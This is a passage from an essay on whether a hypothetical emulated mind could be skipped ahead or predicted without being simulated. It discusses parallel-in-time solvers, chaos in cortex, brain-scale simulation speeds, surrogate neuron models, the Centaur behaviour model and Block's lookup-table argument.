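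The approximations help because a computer can merge two linear rules into one. Multiplying by a and adding b, then multiplying by c and adding d, is the same as multiplying by ac and adding bc + d. So the computer can merge neighbouring steps in pairs, then merge the pairs, and so on. For Ada's 864 million steps, about 30 levels of merging would produce a single rule that runs from one midnight to the next. DEER then makes new approximations around the improved guess and repeats the process.

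On a graphics processor, Lim and colleagues ran a million steps of a network with one state variable in 15 milliseconds, more than 500 times as fast as the usual method, which took 8.7 seconds. With 64 variables, the improvement was only about 25%, because DEER tracks how every variable affects every other, and the number of operations needed to merge steps grows with the cube of the number of variables. If Ada had just one variable for each of her 86 billion neurons, merging two steps would take about 6 × 10^32 operations, whereas simulating a step normally takes 10^18. *Parallelizing MCMC Across the Sequence Length* (2025) describes a version that needs less computation per round because it tracks only each variable's effect on itself, though it generally needs more rounds.

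These methods can finish a simulation sooner by reducing the depth of the computation, but even when they work well, they don't reduce its total work. As *Towards Scalable and Stable Parallelization of Nonlinear RNNs* (2024) explains, each round operates on the entire sequence. If DEER needed three rounds for Ada's day, the computer would produce about 2.6 billion whole-brain states. Of these, 864 million would be correct, one for each step of the day, and most of the rest would be provisional and wrong. To handle all the steps at once, the operator would also need 864 million times as many processors as a single step uses.

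### Why the number of rounds depends on chaos

The number of rounds such a method needs depends largely on whether small differences between two states grow or shrink. The largest Lyapunov exponent, λ, measures this. If two runs of a system start a tiny distance d apart, they will be roughly d × e^(λt) apart after t steps. The halving rule in the example has λ = ln(1/2), about −0.69 per step, so differences shrink. A rule that doubled the quantity would have λ of about +0.69, so differences would grow.

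Gonzalez, Kozachkov and colleagues (2025), in *Predictability Enables Parallelization of Nonlinear State Space Models*, define λ for systems with many variables. Let J(t) be the matrix, or table, showing how much each variable after step t changes per small change in each variable before that step. Then λ is the limit, as T grows, of (1/T) × log‖J(T) × ... × J(2) × J(1)‖, where the double bars measure how much the product of these matrices can stretch a small difference. They call a system predictable if λ is negative.

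Suppose the exponent is positive and differences in Ada's state double every 10 milliseconds. A rounding error of one part in 10^16 grows as large as the state itself after about 53 doublings, or half a second. Making the starting state a million times more accurate delays the failure by only 20 doublings, or a fifth of a second.

The same growth also makes DEER's corrections less effective. DEER corrects a guessed trajectory until every state follows from the previous one. If λ is negative, an error early in the guess has little effect on later states, so distant parts of the trajectory can become correct at the same time. If λ is positive, a guess can obey the update rule everywhere except for a tiny error at the first step and still be far from the correct trajectory. The mismatch DEER tries to reduce is then tiny, so it gives little indication of how far the guess has to move. Correct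 states tend to spread forward gradually from the start, much as in an ordinary run.

For predictable systems, Gonzalez and colleagues prove that the running time can grow as slowly as (log T)². For Ada's 864 million steps, (log₂ T)² is about 900, though the actual running time would be some multiple of that. When they tested the prediction on random neural networks, the number of rounds rose sharply where λ crossed zero. DEER was about ten times faster than an ordinary run on the predictable side of that boundary and about ten times slower on the other side.

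DEER needed 30,000 rounds to compute 30,000 steps of the Lorenz system, a three-variable model of convection that is a standard example of chaos. The exponent alone doesn't determine the number of rounds. Two other chaotic systems in the tests, Chua's circuit and the Rössler system, had similar exponents of 0.02 and 0.01, but Chua's circuit needed 697 rounds and the Rössler system needed 29,288. If the update rule is linear, DEER finishes in one round even when differences grow.

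A positive exponent also doesn't rule out other shortcuts. One example is the procedure that repeatedly doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops any whole part. It is chaotic because every step doubles small differences, but anyone who has the starting number in binary can find the result after a million steps by skipping the first million digits. So chaos is an obstacle for parareal and DEER, but it isn't the same as computational irreducibility.

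### Jumping between spikes, and running ahead

Event-driven simulation can reduce the total work even when nothing repeats. In a common simple model of a neuron, the voltage decays towards a resting level and jumps when a spike arrives from another neuron. The neuron spikes if its voltage reaches a threshold. Between arrivals, a formula gives the voltage exactly. If the voltage starts V millivolts above rest, then after t milliseconds it is V × e^(−t/τ) millivolts above rest, where τ is a constant. If τ is 20 milliseconds and V is 10, the voltage after 30 milliseconds is about 2.2 millivolts above rest, and finding it takes one calculation instead of 300 steps of 0.1 milliseconds. The program keeps a list of upcoming spikes, jumps to the earliest, and updates only the neurons that receive it.

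A neuron that received ten spikes per second would need ten of these calculations instead of 10,000 steps. Real cortical neurons receive thousands of spikes per second, even at rest, according to *Critical Scaling of Novelty in the Cortex* (Ribeiro, Vakili and colleagues, 2025). At 5,000 per second, the program would need 5,000 calculations, half the number of steps, and each would take more computation than an ordinary step. Ada's neurons also have ion channels, whose equations have no such formula. Her program could take longer steps when a neuron's voltage was barely changing, but it couldn't jump straight to the next spike.

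Time Warp, which the computer scientist David Jefferson published in 1985, speeds up simulations that many processors share. Normally, a processor has to wait until it knows that no other processor will send it an earlier event. Under Time Warp, it runs ahead anyway and saves copies of its state as it goes. Suppose the processor that simulates the left half of Ada's brain has reached 50 milliseconds past noon when a spike arrives from the right half, timed at 31 milliseconds past. It then does the following:

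1. It restores a copy of its state from before the spike's time.
2. It sends a cancellation for each spike that it sent after that time. Any processor that has already used one of those spikes has to roll back as well.
3. It runs forward again with the late spike included.

The final result is the same as if every processor had waited. Whether anyone experiences the discarded 19 milliseconds is a separate question. The processors do more work in total because they repeat some of it, and the method saves more time when fewer messages arrive late. In *Warp Speed* (2013), Barnes, Carothers, Jefferson and LaPre reported that an artificial benchmark ran 97 times as fast on nearly two million processor cores as on a sixtieth of that number. But about 200 million fibres connect the two halves of a human brain, so late spikes would be common unless the processors stayed at almost the same simulated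 time, and then running ahead would save little time.

### Whether brains amplify small differences

In 1988 Haim Sompolinsky, Andrea Crisanti and Hans-Jürgen Sommers analysed networks in which every model neuron connects to every other with a random strength. Activity dies away if the connections are weak and becomes chaotic above a critical strength, with a sharp boundary in very large networks. The model neurons' activity varies smoothly instead of spiking, and brains aren't wired at random, so the analysis shows only that large networks can easily be chaotic.

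London, Roth and colleagues (2010), in *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding*, looked for the same effect in living rats. They found that one extra spike in a cortical neuron produces about 28 additional spikes among the neurons it connects to. If each of those had a similar effect, the fifth round would produce about 17 million spikes. Inhibition and overlapping connections presumably prevent such rapid growth, but two runs of the network that began one spike apart could still end up completely different. London and colleagues also calculated that this amplification makes each neuron's voltage vary by 2.2 to 4.5 millivolts in a way that carries no information, and concluded that the cortex probably relies mainly on how often neurons fire and less on exactly when.

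A simulation, unlike a living brain, can be run twice from the same state. In *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos*, Nolte, Reimann and colleagues (2019) used a detailed model of 31,346 neurons from a rat's cortex, with about 36 million synapses. They fixed all the random numbers in the model, so that two runs from a saved state would be identical, and then added a single spike to one run. The two runs diverged completely. Even a tiny pulse of current, which at first moved most spikes by less than 0.05 milliseconds, eventually had the same effect. When they cut the feedback between neurons by giving each one a recording of its inputs, an extra spike caused only a small disturbance that soon faded, which showed that the chaos came from the network and not from individual neurons.

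Ribeiro and colleagues used light to trigger a few spikes in single neurons of awake mice. Within 132 milliseconds, about 15% of the other recorded neurons fired more. The effect was brief, and it fits their simulations of a network at the boundary between activity that fades and activity that sustains itself. In *Local and thalamic origins of correlated ongoing and sensory-evoked cortical activities*, silencing the local cortex reduced the spread of neurons' responses to whisker movements by 62%, which suggests that the local network amplifies variability. This result is harder to interpret because silencing also made the responses smaller. Relative to their average size, their spread fell by only 14%.

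There is also evidence that input can stabilize a system. When Nolte and colleagues gave their model input like that from the senses, the input temporarily overcame the chaos, and some spikes recurred with millisecond precision. Stimuli usually make neurons in monkeys' visual cortex less variable too, although *Size tuning of neural response variability in laminar circuits* found that very small stimuli can have the opposite effect. Gonzalez and colleagues got a similar result with DEER, which needed 30,000 rounds to compute the Lorenz system but only three to compute a second system that followed the Lorenz system's path using a stream of measurements from it.

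This kind of parallel method helps only if someone has the input in advance. If Ada listened to recorded music, it might handle the parts of her brain that follow the music. But most of what she sees in her garden depends on where she walks and looks, so the operator can't supply it before simulating her. The garden is also part of the state, and a small difference in her brain can change where she steps and therefore what she sees next.

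Brain activity can also look simple on a large scale. Gallego, Perich and colleagues reported in *Long-term stability of cortical population dynamics underlying consistent behavior* (2020) that a few combined patterns captured much of the activity they recorded in monkeys' motor cortex. The patterns stayed similar for up to two years as the monkeys repeated the same task. They may help predict a movement, but they don't provide the voltage of every neuron. Having few dimensions also doesn't make a system stable, since the Lorenz system has only three and is chaotic.

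At Ada's level of detail, her brain is probably chaotic for much of the day. The evidence comes from small pieces of rodent cortex and models of them, so this could be wrong for a whole human brain. If it is right, parallel-in-time methods would do little to speed up an exact simulation of her day. They might work much better on a stable large-scale description, if anyone found a useful one.

### Exact and plausible later states

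Noise changes what a method has to achieve. Nolte and colleagues cite an estimate that, in living cortex, a spike arriving at a synapse between two large neurons of a well-studied type triggers the release of a chemical signal only about one time in ten. Their model uses a random number to determine each release. When they restarted it twice from the same saved state with different random numbers, they got two "equally valid" runs. Half a second later, the neurons' voltages in the two runs were no more alike than in runs from unrelated starting states.

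Given Ada's state at noon, a model like this assigns a probability to each of a vast number of possible states at six o'clock. Ada still has one exact evening, because her program is deterministic and any noise in it comes from a number generator whose settings are part of her state. But the biological Ada, if there was one, could have had many different evenings from the same noon, and which of them the program produces is an accident of its random numbers. This gives the operator a reason to accept any other evening that was about as likely.

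Drawing a plausible later state can take far less computation than finding the exact one. Suppose someone tosses a coin a million times and moves one pace left or right after each toss. You need to know all the tosses to find where a particular walk ends. But you can pick a plausible endpoint without simulating any tosses, by drawing one number from a bell curve centred on the start, with a standard deviation of 1,000 paces. Numbers drawn this way have almost the same distribution as the endpoints of real walks.

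Methods such as DEER might also find a plausible trajectory sooner than the exact one. In a chaotic system, many trajectories obey the update rule almost perfectly at every step but end in very different places. An operator could accept any of them, since rounding errors also lead an ordinary run away from the ideal trajectory. Gonzalez and colleagues measured how long DEER takes to settle on one answer, so this operator might need fewer rounds. The computer would still have computed a full afternoon's worth of states.

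To avoid that, the operator would need something like the bell curve for Ada. Her voltages at six might be easy to draw, since their exact values at noon soon stop mattering. Her memories are much harder. If she remembers pricking her thumb on a rose, her thumb should be sore, the rose should be where she remembers it, and anything she decided because of the pain should fit that memory. Nobody has a way to draw such a consistent state without simulating the afternoon that produced it.

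## What brain-scale simulations have shown about speed

An operator who can't skip Ada's afternoon has to simulate it, so how soon she reaches six o'clock depends on how fast a computer can compute her steps. Computers have already simulated networks with as many neurons as a human brain, but every such simulation with a published speed ran far slower than real time and used model neurons much simpler than Ada's. Networks about a million times smaller now run more than twenty times faster than real time.

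In the table, a speed ratio of 1/65 means that one simulated second took 65 seconds of clock time. A "simple" neuron has a single voltage, and a "detailed" one has branches whose voltages can differ.

| Network | Neurons | Synapses | Machine | Neuron model | Speed ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM's Compass, 2012 | 65 billion | 16 trillion | Blue Gene/Q | Simple | 1/388 |
| IBM's larger run, 2012 | About 530 billion | About 137 trillion | Sequoia, a larger Blue Gene/Q | Simple | About 1/1,500 |
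| Digital Brain, 2023 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 14,012 graphics processors | Simple | 1/65 to 1/119 |
| Macaque visual cortex, 2025 | 4.13 million | 24.2 billion | 32 graphics processors | Simple | 1/15 |
| Mouse cortex, 2025 | 9 million | 26 billion | Fugaku | Detailed | 1/32 |
| Jülich's projected network | 20 billion | 100 trillion | JUPITER | Simple | None (a projection, not a run) |
| CerebroSim, 2026 | 86 billion | 100 trillion | LineShine, 18,432 nodes | Simple | Unknown |
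| Cortical microcircuit, 2026 | 77,169 | About 300 million | Four Graphcore chips | Simple | 22.7 |

### Networks run and networks projected

The figures for IBM's Compass come from the survey of earlier work in *Digital Twin Brain* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023). Later in 2012, IBM announced a run with more than 10^14 synapses, about as many as a human brain has. IBM reported the slowdown of about 1,500 times.

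Lu and colleagues also describe their own network, the Digital Brain. One simulated second took 65 seconds when its neurons fired an average of seven times per second, 78.8 seconds at 15 times per second and 118.8 seconds at 30. More firing slowed the simulation because the computer had more messages to deliver. At those speeds, a simulated day would take between two and four months. Each step covered a millisecond, ten times as long as one of Ada's, so the computer calculated 1,000 states per simulated second.

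A simulation of the mouse cortex comes closest to Ada's level of detail. It has 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, according to the Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations*. It ran on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku and includes the neurons' branches (University of Electro-Communications, 2025). Each simulated second took at most 32 seconds to compute. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute told GeekWire that simulations this detailed are often thousands of times slower than real time, even when much smaller.

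Fugaku has 7.6 million processor cores, so it simulated little more than one neuron per core. A human brain has about 9,600 times as many neurons as the model. If clock time grew in proportion and Fugaku's memory could hold the network, simulating one second of a human brain at this level of detail would take about three and a half days, and simulating Ada's day would take more than 800 years.

Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, ran a network with more than twice as many synapses as the Digital Brain. They used most of LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen that ranked first in the world in June (Kovac, 2026, *China’s LineShine supercomputer tops global rankings*). The computation took between 2,867 and 2,930 seconds, but Feng and colleagues don't state how much simulated time this covered or how long each step was. The speed ratio was about 1/2,900 if the run covered one second,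 or about 1/48, faster than the Digital Brain, if it covered a minute.

When Feng and colleagues enlarged the network in proportion to the machine, from 144 nodes (the separate computers that make up a supercomputer) to 18,432, the computation time hardly changed, so a machine 128 times as large could simulate a network 128 times as large at about the same speed. Speeding up a network of fixed size is harder. The whole-brain network ran about 3.8 times as fast on four times as many nodes, but a network half that size ran only about 5.7 times as fast on eight times as many, because the nodes spent more of their time waiting for messages.

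The Jülich figure is for a network that its designers expect to fit on JUPITER, a supercomputer at the Jülich Research Centre in Germany. In *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) describe software they wrote to build a network directly in the memory of graphics processors. They ran the macaque model in the table, which represents each of 32 cortical areas with one square millimetre of cortex. They also ran a random network on up to 1,024 processors. At 1,024, it had about 230 million neurons and 2.6 trillion synapses.

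Golosio and colleagues used dry runs to make estimates for larger networks. Four processes each built their own share of a much bigger network, as if thousands of other processes were building the rest. From results like these, they concluded that JUPITER could accommodate 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, roughly the size of the human cerebral cortex. Tangermann, in *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer*, made the stronger claim that the team had demonstrated that such a network could run on JUPITER. Because no neurons fire in a dry run, it can show that a network would fit in memory but not how fast it would run.

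### Small circuits that run faster than real time

Researchers often compare the speed of simulators using a model of the circuit beneath one square millimetre of cortical surface, which Tobias Potjans and Markus Diesmann based on data from rats and cats. In 2018, the model ran 20 times slower than real time on SpiNNaker, a computer built for neural simulation. A year later, another team ran it in real time on SpiNNaker. By 2023, a cluster of 35 reprogrammable circuit boards had run it 20 times faster than real time.

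Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators*, raised the record to 22.7 times real time with four Graphcore machine-learning chips. Simulating a day of the circuit's activity takes about an hour. Each of the 5,888 cores has its own 624 kilobytes of memory and can read any part of it in six clock cycles, whereas cores in an ordinary computer spend much of their time waiting for data from separate memory chips.

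Using eight chips instead of four made the simulation slower. Each 0.1-millisecond step took about 4.4 microseconds to run on four chips and at least 6.4 on eight, so with eight the simulation ran at most 15.6 times as fast as real time. The neurons need so little calculation that dividing it among more cores saved less time than the extra communication took.

The common standards for this benchmark require a program to compute every 0.1-millisecond step in order, so it can't jump between spikes as an event-driven simulation does. The fastest of these runs was more than 450 times as fast as the slowest, but both computed 10,000 steps for each simulated second, so the difference in speed is not evidence of a shortcut.

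A slow simulation is not evidence that a computation is irreducible. Someone could simulate Rule 90 by hand at one cell per minute, even though the digit test gives any cell almost at once. The Digital Brain took 65 seconds per simulated second because of its hardware, its program and the number of spikes. Nobody has shown that its later states require that much computation, and Lu and colleagues did not set out to test this.

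### Why large networks run slowly

Large brain simulations use only a small part of a supercomputer's capacity for arithmetic. CerebroSim performed about 24 quadrillion operations per second, roughly 1% of the approximately 2,200 quadrillion its nodes could perform. Feng and colleagues report that the mouse cortex simulation performed an estimated 7.3 quadrillion, less than 2% of the 442 quadrillion that Fugaku can perform.

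Estimates that count only operations can overstate a simulation's speed. Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap estimates that simulating a brain at Ada's level of detail takes 10^22 operations per simulated second. A computer with exactly that peak speed would need its full capacity to run her in real time. If it used the same share of its capacity as Fugaku did, her speed ratio would be about 1/60.

Simulations of networks of simple neurons spend most of their time moving data. When a neuron spikes, the program has to look up perhaps thousands of target neurons and add a small amount to the input of each. The targets are scattered through the memory of many nodes, and fetching a number takes much longer than adding to it. Delivering spikes also took the most time on the Graphcore chips, while updating the neurons took the least.

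Spike messages are also too small to use the network between nodes efficiently, because its links work best with messages of several thousand bytes. In CerebroSim, each process sends messages averaging 357 bytes to about 19,000 others. The program bundles messages going the same way to use the links more efficiently.

Wiring also affects speed. Lu and colleagues built an artificial brain in which each small block of neurons connected only to two neighbouring blocks, and it ran much faster than a network of the same size with realistic long-range connections. Their survey also includes two runs on Japan's K computer. A network of 1.86 billion neurons took 2,481 seconds per simulated second, while another with more than three times as many neurons took 322 seconds on fewer nodes. In the second network, connections depended on the distance between neurons. The two runs also used different software,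 so the wiring may account for only part of the improvement.

Memory is a further limit. Schöfmann and colleagues store each synapse in seven bytes. At that rate, 100 trillion synapses would take up 700 trillion bytes and fill nearly 780,000 Graphcore chips. Going from four chips to eight already slowed the small circuit down, so a whole brain spread over hundreds of thousands of chips is unlikely to run at 22.7 times real time.

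CerebroSim can avoid storing its synapses by regenerating them. A random-number formula determines which neurons each neuron connects to, how strongly and with what delay, and none of this changes during the run. Whenever a neuron spikes, the program can apply the formula again and get the same connections. In a test on 144 nodes, this method and a more compact index reduced memory use to 21.8% of the usual amount. Regenerating synapses is the reverse of memoisation, because the computer repeats a calculation to avoid storing its result.

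### A rough ceiling on the speed ratio

Even if calculation took no time, spikes would still take time to travel between nodes. On LineShine, a message takes 1.07 microseconds per hop. If every step has to wait for at least one hop, and each step covers 100 microseconds of simulated time, the simulation can run at most about 93 times as fast as real time (100 / 1.07).

For Ada's day, the hops alone would take 15.4 minutes, so on these assumptions the maximum ratio is slightly below 100, the speed that Schöfmann and colleagues say modellers hope to achieve. If each message had to make three hops, passing through two other nodes, the maximum ratio would fall to about 31.

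The ceiling is higher if signals in the simulated brain take longer to arrive. A spike needs time to travel along a nerve fibre, and the program can use that time to deliver the message. In general:

speed ratio ≤ shortest signal delay between nodes / time to send a message

If every connection between neurons on different nodes had a delay of at least 1 millisecond, the nodes would need to exchange spikes only once every ten steps, and the ceiling would be about 930. CerebroSim's delays range from 1 to 354 steps and average about 76. Its program sends the urgent spikes first and the others while the calculation continues. But a single connection with a one-step delay is enough to make two nodes wait for each other at every step, so the ceiling doesn't depend on the average delay. An operator could keep neurons connected by short delays on the same node, which might be practical for many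 of them because they would mostly be neighbours in the brain.

A program can also start work on a step before all the spikes for that step have arrived, so the ceiling of 93 doesn't strictly apply to it. In *OACM*, Feng, Zeng and colleagues (2026) use a limited form of the method behind Time Warp. Their nodes synchronise once every several steps, and when a spike arrives late, the program returns only the affected neurons to an earlier step. On a model of a marmoset's brain, using up to 174 nodes, the program has so far run at most 1.4 times as fast as the simulator it was based on.

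Other hardware could allow much faster simulation. Light crosses a metre in 3.3 nanoseconds, so a computer one metre across could in principle exchange signals fast enough for a ratio of about 30,000, even with one-step delays. At the ratio of five million in Bradley and Saad's story about Emma, light travels only six millimetres in the time available for each step, so any two neurons that could affect each other within one step would have to be simulated on hardware less than six millimetres apart.

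Power may become a problem sooner. The Graphcore chips used about 13 billionths of a joule each time a spike reached a target. Synapses in the small circuit carried an average of 3.2 spikes per second. If 100 trillion synapses carried spikes at that rate, the same chips would need about 4 megawatts to simulate them in real time and about 400 megawatts to simulate them 100 times faster than real time. A human brain runs on about 20 watts. Ada would presumably need far more power than these chips would, because her neurons have ion channels and branches.

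### How much of a brain these runs reproduce

None of these networks is a copy of a particular brain, and none produces anything that a particular person would say or do. Thomas Nowotny, a professor at the University of Sussex, said in an interview that Tangermann quotes that even if researchers can make simulations the size of a brain, "we can't make simulations of the brain". The State of Brain Emulation Report, by Zanichelli and colleagues, distinguishes emulation from simulation much as Sandberg and Bostrom do, and by that standard the large simulations aren't emulations.

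The wiring in these simulations is largely statistical. Lu and colleagues used scans that divide the brain into cubes three millimetres wide, and a cube of cortex in their model holds about 834,000 neurons. They estimated from the scans how strongly one cube connects to another, but used random numbers to pick which neurons connect. CerebroSim uses scans in a similar way. Changing the starting value for its random numbers would produce a different set of connections from the same scans.

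CerebroSim's method of saving computer memory depends on this randomness. Neuroscientists generally think that a person's memories depend on which of their neurons connect and how strongly. A short formula is unlikely to regenerate connections that developed over a lifetime, so a computer running Ada would probably have to store most of her connections.

Lu and colleagues adjusted their network to match blood oxygen measurements from a scan of a living brain. In a task where people evaluated what they saw, the simulated and measured signals had a correlation of more than 0.65. Each signal combines the activity of hundreds of thousands of neurons, so networks with very different connections might match it equally well. The correlation is reasonable evidence that the model captures some large-scale activity, but weak evidence that it captures anything about an individual's thoughts.

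Researchers lack the data they need to do better. Zanichelli and colleagues treat recordings of neurons' activity and maps of their connections as separate requirements, because wiring alone doesn't fully determine how each neuron will respond. The fruit fly brain that researchers finished mapping in 2024 has 54.5 million synapses, and a human brain has nearly two million times as many. Feng and colleagues write that no single method can yet record individual spikes, wiring and whole-brain activity together.

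Researchers have built basic models that include all the neurons of worms, larval zebrafish and fruit flies, but no existing model has all the components an emulation would need, according to Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*.

CerebroSim does not model learning. Its synapses keep the same strength throughout the run because Feng and colleagues judged that there wasn't enough biological evidence to model how synapses change across a whole brain. If Ada's synapses were also fixed, the computer could run all 216 million steps of her afternoon and she would probably still remember very little of it at six o'clock.

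## Predicting what a mind will do without running it

If Ada has called her sister on each of the last fifty Sundays and today is Sunday, an operator who knows nothing about her neurons can safely predict that she will call this evening. To predict what words she will use, how she would take the news that her sister was ill, or what she would do in any situation, a method has to match more of her behaviour, and at some point it may have to contain something very like her.

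### Surrogates for single neurons

A program can reproduce a model neuron's output without simulating what happens inside the neuron. Beniaguev, Segev and London (2021), in *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks*, started with a detailed computer model of a layer 5 pyramidal cell, a large type of neuron that carries signals out of the cortex. They trained artificial neural networks to reproduce the model's outgoing spikes from its incoming spikes, at one-millisecond resolution. Such a network is a surrogate model, meaning a model trained or built to give the same outputs as a detailed simulation with less computation.

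An artificial neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units, and adding layers lets it capture more complicated relationships. Matching the pyramidal cell took five to eight layers. According to *Functional Connectome* (2022), the best network had seven hidden layers (those between the input and the output) of 128 units each. Much of the difficulty came from the cell's NMDA receptors, which pass more current when the membrane around them is already excited, so inputs that arrive close together on one branch can strengthen each other. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed these receptors from the cell model, a network with one hidden layer was enough.

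In 2023, Aaron Spieler and colleagues matched the same cell with a surrogate that keeps a fading memory of past inputs and needs fewer than 10,000 adjustable numbers. The earlier network had millions, so the depth that Beniaguev and colleagues found partly reflects the kind of network they used. *Functional Connectome* describes training one network to reproduce the outputs of another, including a model of circuits in the hippocampal formation, a part of the brain involved in memory. All of this work copied computer models, and living neurons may be harder to match.

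Suppose an operator replaced each of Ada's 86 billion neurons with a surrogate that worked in steps of one millisecond. Her day would take 86.4 million steps instead of 864 million, and the computer would no longer have to calculate her ion channels. But it would still have to pass every spike from neuron to neuron in the right order, so this would still be a simulation of Ada, only a coarser one. If her mind depends on the signals between neurons, it would probably still exist. Her evening might turn out differently, though, because imperfect surrogates would add or drop spikes all day, and Nolte and colleagues found that one extra spike eventually changed the activity of their whole simulated circuit.

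### Predicting choices in experiments

Other models predict behaviour directly, without modelling neurons. Binz, Akata and colleagues presented Centaur, a general model of human choices, in 2024 and published the final version of the paper in *Nature* in 2025. They took Meta's language model Llama 3.1 and trained it further on Psych-101, a collection of written records from 160 psychology experiments in which more than 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices. In a typical experiment, someone chooses repeatedly between two slot machines and sees the winnings each time. Given the instructions and the person's choices so far, Centaur assigns a probability to each possible next choice.

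Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on participants whose data they had left out of the training. Its score was the average negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to each choice the participants actually made, so lower is better. Centaur scored about 0.44. Models that psychologists had designed for the particular tasks scored about 0.56, and Llama without the extra training scored 0.58. A model that gave every actual choice a probability of 64% would score 0.44, and one that gave 57% would score 0.56.

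That is a real improvement, but still far from reproducing a person. Psych-101 has an average of about 170 choices per participant, and a model that gives each actual choice a probability of 64% gives the whole series a probability of about one in 10^32. Some of this uncertainty may come from the participants, who don't always choose the same way in the same situation, and no model could remove that part. But the experiments offer only a few options at a time, whereas Ada has thousands of words to choose from when she speaks. Centaur also learns about people in general, and its only information about a new participant is what that person has done so far in the experiment.

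Centaur can also behave in ways that no person would. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues reported in 2025 that it could recall a string of 256 digits, whereas most people manage about seven. Its accuracy on tasks like those in its training data is therefore weak evidence about what it would do on other kinds of task.

Centaur's critics mostly object to calling it a model of cognition. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur is on the way to being a unified model of behaviour, but not of cognition, because it proposes no mechanism for how people think. The same method would probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity, whether or not people produced them. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that comparing only outputs could rate a system that thinks as equivalent to one that doesn't.

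These are serious complaints for psychologists who want an explanation, but a model of behaviour without cognition would be ideal for an operator who wants to avoid creating anyone. The critics have not shown that Centaur is such a model. They point out that its designers didn't specify any cognitive mechanisms, but the training may have produced some anyway. Binz and colleagues report that Centaur's internal activity corresponded more closely to recordings from human brains after the extra training, though this correlation doesn't show that Centaur thinks or feels. I expect most functionalists would regard a predictor of slot-machine choices as far too limited to be the person whose choices it predicts. If they are right, Centaur is at least a small example of getting a person's output without recreating the person.

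### A table of every conversation

Suppose the operator installs a text line in Ada's flat and wants to know what she would reply to anything a visitor might type. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, described a machine that could answer such questions without any model of a brain. A large team of programmers first lists every conversation that someone could type in an hour and in which one party's remarks all make sense. The machine then works like this:

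1. The visitor types a sentence, A.
2. The machine finds all the listed conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B.
3. The visitor types C, and the machine looks for conversations that begin with A, B, C, and so on.

Block suggests that the programmers would do best to imitate a specific person, such as his Aunt Bertha. They could use a psychological or physiological theory of her to work out exactly what she would say.

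Nobody could build the machine, because there are too many possible conversations. If a conversation is 1,000 words long and each word comes from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10,000^1,000 = 10^4000 possible sequences, compared with about 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. Most of these sequences are nonsense, but excluding them still leaves too many. Block supposes that there are 10^15 meaningful 20-word sentences, a figure he admits is arbitrary. Fifty of them make 1,000 words, which gives 10^750 conversations. He estimates that an hour-long conversation has 100 sentences, which gives 10^1500.

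He also describes a smaller table that stores only one reply to each remark. If the visitor types half of the 1,000 words, only those 500 can vary, and the table has 10^2000 branches. Adding sight would make the table larger. A grid of 100 by 100 dots, each black or white, can show about 10^3010 different pictures, so covering a single glance at it would take more entries than the smaller table needs for the whole conversation.

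Block accepts that the machine may be physically impossible. He is arguing against a definition of intelligence as simply the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says, and an imaginary counterexample is enough to refute a definition. The machine has this capacity, yet he thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. He compares it to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The games may be brilliant, but they are no evidence of how intelligent that person is.

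Block argues in a footnote that the machine would fail to think even if other people had not done its thinking for it. If the same table had come into existence by a cosmic accident, the machine would be just as unintelligent, because finding an entry and printing it is too simple a process to count as thought.

*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, agrees that his lookup-table machine lacks intelligence, but holds that the machine's use of language shows this, rather than its internal process. In *Can Pure Lookup Tables Be Conscious?*, Corbin (2001) quotes the computer scientist Hal Finney, who gave a reason to doubt that conclusion. Finney argued that the machine's current position in the table carries as much information as a brain does, and that each change of position depends on experience just as a change in a brain does. Corbin hoped to refute this for a complete table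 but left the question open.

Finney's argument depends on what the table lists. Specifying which of 10^2000 branches a conversation has reached takes about 6,600 bits, less than a kilobyte, so the position in Block's table carries far less information than a brain does. If the table instead listed every possible state of Ada's brain, the position in it would be her state, and looking up the next entry would give the same x(n+1) as calculating it.

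Block's argument is about intelligence, which may exist without consciousness, and vice versa. Still, many people draw the same conclusion about consciousness. *GAZP vs. GLUT*, an essay about giant lookup tables, treats them as a standard objection to defining consciousness as a pattern of inputs and outputs.

Even if nobody is conscious while the machine consults its table, something has to fill the table first. The right entries could arise by accident, but the chance is vanishingly small. If the operator wants Ada's actual replies and has no other way to predict them, the operator has to run Ada once for each of the table's 10^2000 branches. Those runs include every cruel conversation that fits into 1,000 words, as well as every possible wording of any terrible news the operator hoped to spare her.

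Nobody could store such a table, so any device that answers as well as one would have to generate its replies from something much smaller. The size of the table shows that the device must do a lot of computing, but not that the computing must be of a kind that produces experience. *Any Realizable Implementation of a Sufficiently Large Lookup Table Must Be Conscious*, by the blogger julianrdcosta, therefore goes too far in concluding that the device would have to be conscious.

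Block doubts that even a very detailed simulation would think. He imagines a robot whose computer holds a description of your psychological mechanisms and deduces from it what you would say. He then replaces the computer with a tiny person who speaks only Chinese and follows a manual. This person doesn't understand the question "Who is your favourite philosopher?" but can work out that you would answer "Heraclitus". Block extends the doubt to machines that simulate your neurons or your elementary particles, though he says his argument for this extension is incomplete.

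If he is right, an operator could run Ada in full without anyone thinking her thoughts, which would cast doubt on premise 2. But functionalists can draw an answer from another of his footnotes, where he allows that some symbol-manipulating systems are intelligent. He says that the others lack intelligence because the causal relations among their states don't mirror those among our mental states. An emulation like Ada reproduces the brain's internal dynamics, so she may well meet this condition.

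### Whether every reproduction contains the original

If running Ada is the only way to fill the table, her own states have to occur somewhere in the process. Krumm and Müller's conjecture of computational sourcehood is a similar claim about computations in general.

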